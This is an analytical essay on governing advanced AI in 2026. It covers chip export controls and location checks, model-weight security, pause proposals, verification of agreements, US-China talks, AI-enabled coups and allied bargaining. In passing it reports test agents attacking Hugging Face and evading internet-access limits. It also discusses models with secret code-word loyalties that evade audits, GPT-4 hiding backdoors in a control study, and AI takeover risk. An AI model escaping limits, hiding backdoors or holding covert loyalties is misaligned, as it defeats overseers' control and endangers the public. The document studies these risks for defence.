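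A Chinese firm barred from buying an advanced chip could instead rent time on one in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect three days later, according to Head Topics. Data-centre owners might respond by building in a country the rule doesn't cover. The exemption keeps down the cost to American cloud companies, but it also makes much of the rule's effect depend on how carefully those companies check their customers.

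Smuggling is harder to measure. Zvi alleges in *AI #195* that a suspected Chinese spy's companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips into China. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations groundless. A billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, which is less than 1% of the American total but enough for a serious AI project.

Export controls also risk retaliation. China dominates the supply of rare-earth minerals, which are used in motors and electronics. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that China's shipments of them remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Such a shortage would badly hurt a robot industry that needed to double every year.

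### Locating and registering chips

A register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The simplest version needs no new technology, because chips have serial numbers and most are in large data centres. A government could require owners on its territory to declare their chips within a year or so. Owners who meant to break the rules would not declare theirs, so inspectors would also need the manufacturers' sales records.

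A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server's message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so he cannot make a distant chip seem close. He could still extract the key or disconnect the chip, though disconnecting it would alert the authorities that it was missing.

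The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the United States in 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. NVIDIA has developed optional software that lets data-centre operators confirm where their chips are. This software is useful to honest operators who fear theft, but because it is optional, it does little against operators who want to hide chips.

If manufacturers have to build stronger protection into the chip itself, preparation takes much longer. Suppose the new design takes 18 months and the world's AI computing capacity then doubles every year. If owners retired no old chips, half of all capacity would have the feature after two and a half years and seven-eighths after four and a half. Faster growth in chip production would shorten the wait, but better software would make the old chips more useful. If an eighth of five million chips lacked the feature, a tenfold gain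 in software efficiency would let those 625,000 chips do the work of more than six million.

Some proposals would go further and make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. That could enforce an agreement automatically, but whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's computers. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over fears that its chips contained hidden controls of this kind. A location check is much easier for buyers to accept. None of these methods covers chips that China makes for itself, unless China takes part.

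### Protecting trained models

A lead in chips is worth less if a rival can steal the model that runs on them. Because a model is a very large file, a company can slow theft by limiting the total rate at which data leaves the data centre. If the file is a terabyte and the limit is a megabyte a second, copying it takes almost 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years.

The limit also restricts legitimate use. Ten kilobytes a second is about 2,500 tokens, enough for about 50 users receiving 50 tokens a second each. A company could accept this for a model that only its own researchers used, but not for a product with millions of customers. The models that matter most for an intelligence explosion might therefore be easier to protect than the ones on sale, if their owner is willing to inconvenience its researchers.

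Protecting the file does not protect the ideas behind it, because an employee can remember a training method and a spy can photograph notes. Better security also needs trusted hardware, staff checks and buildings that resist intrusion, which is why RAND expected the work to take years. The June order makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to the Federal Register. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and China can make the same plans.

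Security is especially important for a country that wants to slow its AI development. If it stops work on a model and a rival then steals the model, the rival gets the technology and can keep developing it while the first country has stopped.

### Slowing development

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate with one another, and that governments cooperate. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, while Trump replied that the United States could not let China take the lead.

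A company can pause on its own within days. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, after agents it was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It paused more work in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. These pauses gave engineers time to fix particular security failures and did not slow the industry much. Two weeks is an eighth of a doubling at one doubling every four months. Zvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by 19 November.

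A longer slowdown needs several companies to act together, which can conflict with antitrust law. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce look much like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. A government could grant an exemption or set the limits itself. It would also have to decide what to limit. Training runs are relatively easy to count, but a company could obey a cap on training and use the same chips to run more AI systems that do research.

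Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue for slowing AI development before the danger is obvious. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the federal testing centre, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until the world has the security and governance it needs to brake when it matters most. If AI would fully automate research in two years at full speed, and a verification system would take three, a six-month pause would still leave the system six months late. At half speed, automating research would take four years, so the system would be ready a year before then.

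The usual objection to slowing AI development is that if one side slows down, its rivals benefit. A leader who is three months ahead and stops loses the lead in three months. If it continues at half speed while its rival works at full speed, the lead lasts six months. If both go at half speed, the rival needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's present position. A joint slowdown therefore lengthens the lead in calendar time, so it appeals more to the leader than to the follower. To get the follower to agree, the leader might have to offer something else, such as chips or a guaranteed share of later gains.

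The objection is weaker if the follower mostly copies. DeepSeek built on American methods, so slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. They could still do their own research, and a leader cannot easily tell how much of a rival's progress depends on copying. Bessent takes the opposite view from Christiano and says that keeping the American lead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

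Delay has an economic cost too. If the world economy grew by 3% instead of 30% for one year, output at the end of that year would be about a fifth lower than it could have been, and patients would wait longer for new medicines. These are large losses if the danger turns out not to be real, but small compared with the expected harm from AI if Christiano's estimate of the danger is even roughly right.

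### Checking an agreement without exposing secrets

An early agreement between rival states can last only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Governments would not let foreign inspectors read the code of their most valuable models, so inspectors have to learn a few facts without seeing the rest.

Inspectors can start by comparing the number of chips an owner declares with the electricity the data centre uses. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.7 kilowatts, so a data centre that uses 100 megawatts could run roughly 59,000 of them. If its owner declares 20,000, inspectors can ask what uses the rest of the power. This check works well at large sites, but a hidden group of 10,000 chips would need only about 17 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Inspectors would therefore also have to count chips as they left the production line.

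Checking what the chips do is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. The developer regularly saves the state of its model, keeps the files secret, and gives inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later the inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random and have them repeated on a sealed computer that both sides trust. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.

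If a share f of the record is false and inspectors check n stretches, their chance of finding at least one false stretch is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the record is false, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of catching it. If the run is divided into 10,000 stretches, inspectors have to repeat 3% of the computation to make those checks, which would cost about $30 million for a $1 billion run. The checks cover only declared computers, so they cannot find a training run at a secret site.

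These methods also work less well once AI does most of the research. A chip running an AI that designs medical equipment looks much the same from outside as one running an AI that designs missiles. Inspectors could more easily confirm that chips were switched off, or that each side had no more than an agreed number. A limit on numbers would restrict useful work along with dangerous work, so states might accept it only if it were short-lived or set high. Either kind of agreement would need sealed computers, chip records and trained inspectors to be in place beforehand, and engineers have not yet shown that the more ambitious tools would work against a determined state.

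### American measures up to December 2026

On 29 September Trump signed two documents, one of them an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition could matter later, because a law on reporting or testing has to state which systems it covers.

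The other was a voluntary accord with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and Musk's xAI, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Audits could expose careless practices, but each company hires its own auditor, and the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

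In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, is building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models. Members did not discuss new laws at the first meeting, but according to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

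In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave AGI planning to a different body, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee that the Pentagon had to set up by April 2026. The committee has to study how AI might develop into AGI, what rivals are doing, and how the armed forces should adopt and control such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its mandate is closer than the task force's to the argument about growth and military power, though it covers only the military.

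The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections. The new Congress meets in January, just before these reports are due. Some Democrats want binding safeguards, and Representative Lori Trahan has criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Public opinion may help them, since 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails in a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto any that Congress passed. Congress can more easily hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to defence spending.

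### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May. In September they agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

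An alert channel costs almost nothing and could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated the attack as deliberate. The channel would be much less useful for judging how close a rival was to AGI, since neither government would have to report its progress.

After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general and says Xi urged that AI always remain under human control. The new American chip rule took effect the same day, over Chinese objections. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither side has announced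 talks about limiting chips or training, so they are still far from a verified agreement like the one on nuclear weapons, which took nine years to negotiate.

### How these steps compare with CNAS and RAND

CNAS published nine recommendations in August 2026. The table compares four of them with what the United States has announced.

| Recommendation | Nearest step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
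| Track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds | Voluntary access to models and incident reporting | A count of chips and a well-funded testing centre |
| Keep American technology from helping China's AI | The November chip rule | A ban on sales of the H200 |
| Open channels with allies and China that include AGI | The alert channel and the dialogue | A public commitment to discuss AGI |
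| Rehearse when and how to stop China from developing AGI | None announced | The exercise itself |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not show that AGI is on its agenda. Tracking is the most urgent of the four. CNAS describes a sequence in which both states pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it, and then both have it. It warns that nobody may be able to tell when one phase ends and the next begins. This uncertainty increases the risk of mistaken sabotage and of bargains offered too late.

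RAND's Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) put more weight on stability. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if the competing powers first maintain enough stability to arrange it. A rehearsal for stopping China's project could reduce that stability if Beijing learned of it and took it for a plan. The June order tells agencies to harden government and private computer systems, which is closer to Frelinger and Mueller's advice to prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough. That work needs no agreement with China and would be useful even if AGI never arrived, but it does not yet cover the power lines, chip factories and armed forces that a rival could attack instead.

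## Who commands automated forces and who is promised a share

Securing computer systems against attack protects a country from its rivals but not from its own leader. A president who wants to keep power illegally needs soldiers to occupy the parliament, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep paying the soldiers and police. If machines did these jobs, the president would need only to control the machines. Allies have a similar worry, because the state with the most capable machines may stop needing the partners who helped build them.

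### How refusal has stopped coups

In March 1920, troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

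In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says democracies avoid coups mainly because each faction expects to do better by following the rules. A party that loses an election expects decent treatment and another chance to win. When a leader stops accepting this bargain, the people who would have to carry out a coup can still refuse.

AI could make refusal to join a coup much less likely. Suppose a coup needs 50 unit commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.5%. If copies of one AI model commanded all 50 units, they would probably all decide the same way, and the chance would be close to 90%. The real difference is smaller because human officers watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions aren't independent. Uniformity could also help prevent a coup, since a model that reliably refused illegal orders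 would refuse them in every unit.

### From ordinary purchases to a single office

Automated forces could come to obey one office without anybody planning it. An army with a million drones needs a million pilots if each drone has its own, 10,000 if one person can direct a hundred, and ten if one person can direct 100,000. Each improvement saves money and lives but also removes people who could have refused an order. An enemy might also steal the codes for updating the software, which is a good reason to give them to fewer people. Eventually the office that holds the codes can change the whole force's behaviour overnight.

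The common safety rule that weapons should follow human instructions leaves open which humans should command them. Wiblin points out that the rule seems right, but that a country would be extremely unstable if all its weapons followed the same general. In the first part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says robot police could obey only the president, or could also answer to a parliament or a larger electorate. Whichever arrangement came first might be very hard to change, because the machines would enforce it.

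Davidson, whose report set the usual threshold for explosive growth, now studies this danger at Forethought. His AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone who helps build an AI system could secretly make it loyal to himself. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

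A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup would also make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and would have few people to control it. This gives even an unscrupulous leader a reason to hesitate, but only if he doubts the AI's loyalty.

### Machines that obey the law

Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and Shulman thinks automated forces will need to be able to refuse them too. They would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, or a leader could remove their ability to refuse and then give the order.

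But the law does not always settle who is right. In the United States, the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against unrest when he judges that it prevents normal law enforcement. A machine that followed the Act might therefore have to obey the president it was supposed to restrain. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president opposed the congress, the supreme court was divided, and the army chose a side. An automated army would also have to choose, and its developers might have settled the choice years earlier without realising it. Shulman wants rival parties to test the machines on such cases together before approving the principles the machines follow.

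Machines that resist reprogramming are also harder to correct, and the government has to be able to fix mistakes in their rules. One answer is to build the machines to accept a change only if several independent bodies have approved it.

### Dividing the authority to change them

Software can enforce shared control by accepting an update only if, say, five of seven officials sign it with secret keys. The keys could go to the executive, the courts and both main parties in the legislature. Shulman suggests requiring a supermajority for the principles that govern the machines. If the governing party holds 55% of the seats and a change needs two-thirds, it has to persuade about a quarter of the opposition.

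He cites the Federal Election Commission, which supervises American campaign finance, as a body on which both parties have seats. But it often deadlocks, because no party may hold more than three of its six seats and most decisions need four votes. For most of 2020 it had too few members to act. An army could not wait that long to repair a flaw that an enemy was already exploiting. The rules could allow urgent repairs with fewer signatures, but then somebody might hide a forbidden change inside a repair.

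Dividing the military into several forces, each running on a different company's model, would make it harder for one person to control them all. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of obeying an illegal order. If a coup needs all five, its chance of success is one in 100,000. But if any one of them could seize the capital while the others stood by, the chance that at least one obeys is 41%. Division therefore protects against a coup only if no single force can win alone, or if the others are sure to intervene.

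The controls also have to cover the factories. If the stock of military robots doubles every year, half of all robots are less than a year old. A leader who could not reprogram the existing robots might build as many new ones within a year, without the controls.

### Loyalties that inspectors may miss

A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally until it can advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Shulman warns that a contractor could supply the American armed forces with AI that switches sides when it receives a code word. Sabotage by an aircraft maker would also be dangerous, but it could not give the company control of the whole army.

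Testing alone is unlikely to find such a code word. If it consists of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take over 300 years. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) finds that audits of a model's outputs alone can miss narrow loyalties, and that monitoring the training data works better.

Shulman also thinks inspectors might do better to examine everything that goes into a model. Rival parties could write the code and assemble the data together, or each could train its own copy from a shared recipe. But open development can still let a backdoor through. In 2024 an engineer discovered one in XZ Utils, a free program that many computer systems rely on. The person who planted it had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, and the engineer noticed it only because logins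 were taking half a second longer than usual.

Less capable AI might help check more capable AI, since verifying an argument is often easier than finding one. Shulman describes work by the research group Redwood Research in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in the code it wrote. The researchers tested ways to get useful code from it without letting any backdoors through, with some success, but they did not catch every backdoor. An occasional miss might be acceptable in ordinary software, but one missed backdoor in an army's command system could be enough for a coup.

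### Courts and the cost of delay

If a president and a congress gave an automated army conflicting orders, a court would have to decide quickly. Shulman would give supreme courts immediate jurisdiction over such disputes. In 1952, the US Supreme Court took eight weeks to rule that President Truman had seized the country's steel mills illegally, which was fast for such an important case. An automated force could occupy a capital in hours, so it would need a default to follow until the court ruled, such as holding its positions and taking no action against civilians.

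Courts have always depended on other people to enforce their decisions. Machines built to obey court rulings would make judges much more powerful, but would also give a leader more reason to replace the judges with supporters.

Every extra approval takes time, and a warship may have only half a minute to shoot down a missile that appears over the horizon. A country that required three signatures for each shot would lose to one that required none. Approvals are much less of a handicap at home, where few operations need a response within seconds. A government could let its machines defend against missiles automatically but require a day's notice and a judge's approval before they acted against its own citizens. A leader might still describe his opponents as foreign agents, so the machines would need a definition of domestic use that he could not change alone.

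### Several doublings in one term

Over a four-year term of office, an economy growing by 3% a year becomes 13% larger, while one that doubles every year becomes 16 times as large. At Binder's central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, a term contains six to twelve doublings, although the limit on waste heat would probably stop growth before the twelfth. Shulman compares this to having one election for the whole Industrial Revolution, with a British prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today. A country's army could change from human soldiers to almost entirely machines during one leader's term.

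Shulman suggests holding elections more often as change speeds up, though Wiblin observes that few people are calling for six-month terms. The British Parliament could make elections more frequent by ordinary law. The United States would have to amend its constitution, which requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states.

An older American rule might be easier to adapt. The constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so legislators must regularly reconsider whether to maintain it. Congress could make the authority to operate automated forces expire every six months unless both houses renewed it. This would give the opposition regular leverage without new elections. But an enemy would know the expiry date, and a leader could present a vote against renewal as surrender. Congress would also have to pass the law before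 automated forces were introduced, while it could still rely on people to enforce it.

### Rules on autonomous weapons in late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines as weapons that select and attack targets using sensor data instead of human input. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that on 4 September a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible new instrument but left its legal form open.

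The members met in Geneva in November and gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Decisions require consensus, so a single member can block them.

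Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October, 163 states on a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations. Governments agreed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention after talks under it had produced only weaker limits. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would be the most important parties to any treaty on automated armies.

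Even a strong protocol under the convention would do little to prevent coups. The convention covers armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so it would not apply to robot police. Many proposals require human control, but a dictator who gives the orders himself satisfies that requirement. The understanding between Trump and Xi that people should be involved in major military operations has the same gap. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress.

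The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. Extending this ban to the police would protect against a coup better than a general requirement for human control, because a leader would still need people willing to shoot. But Shulman notes that in a world with thousands of robots per person, keeping AI out of the armed forces would be close to complete disarmament. States would accept that only if they could stop anyone who broke the agreement.

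### What the Netherlands could ask for

Shulman's example of an ally with a claim to a share is the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, told Lawfare that customers already wait years for ASML's most advanced lithography machines. American export controls also depend on Dutch cooperation. But American companies build the leading models. The policy researcher Anton Leicht says in a podcast interview with Tom Reed that most countries without such models will by default bear the risks of AI and miss most of the benefits.

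A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* advises European leaders to use companies such as ASML to bargain for a supply of AI models rather than seek full independence. Shulman would ask for more. The table lists his main requests and how far the Dutch could check that the United States was meeting them.

| Request | What the Dutch could check | What would stay uncertain |
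|---|---|---|
| Technical access, so that Dutch experts can test models | How the models they receive behave | Whether American companies keep better ones |
| Inspectors at American data centres | The code and data used in training | Whether another model runs after they leave |
| A treaty on ocean and space resources | Mines and solar farms, from satellite images | Whether the promise will last |
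| No use of AI to manipulate Dutch elections | The rules in a model's training | Who is behind a covert campaign |

Wiblin doubts that these checks would be enough because the United States could show inspectors one model and then use another. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved model and require sealed hardware to confirm that the same model is still running, but they would have to trust the hardware. Shulman adds that an AI as capable as a person could report an illegal attempt to reprogram it. This works only if the AI is really loyal to the agreement, which is what the inspectors are trying to establish. Allies could avoid having to trust an American copy by each training their own from a shared recipe, but many more governments would then have AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

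### What would make the promise hold

Dutch bargaining power is greatest before the breakthrough. ASML can refuse to deliver new machines or service old ones, but an American AI might eventually design a replacement. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese prototype, so the monopoly might end even without AGI. The United States also has leverage because ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. A treaty would not remove the problem, because Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute.

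The Netherlands' safest gains are those it would keep if the promise was not kept. It could ask for payment in chips installed on Dutch soil, copies of trained models and shares in AI companies, and deliver its machines in stages as each payment arrived. The chips and models would lose value as technology improved, and the United States could seize shares held on its territory, but the Netherlands would still be better off than with a promise alone.

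Allies that supply the chip industry would have more leverage as a group. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. If they all agreed to stop deliveries when the United States broke a promise to any one of them, the United States would have to replace the whole supply chain at once. These allies could also ask for some of the keys needed to change the rules that American machines follow. An American government is unlikely to give foreigners a veto over its army's software, but it might accept a veto limited to changes to the rule against seizing ocean and space resources.

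A promise to share is easier to keep if it means giving up little. The 18 million Dutch are about 0.2% of the world's population. An equal share of Shulman's energy budget, a million watts per person, would give them 18 trillion watts, roughly as much as the whole world uses today. If the United States controlled the whole budget, it would still have nearly all of it after giving the Dutch their share. But if every country received an equal share per person, Americans would keep only about 4% of the total, and their government would have far more to gain by breaking its promises.
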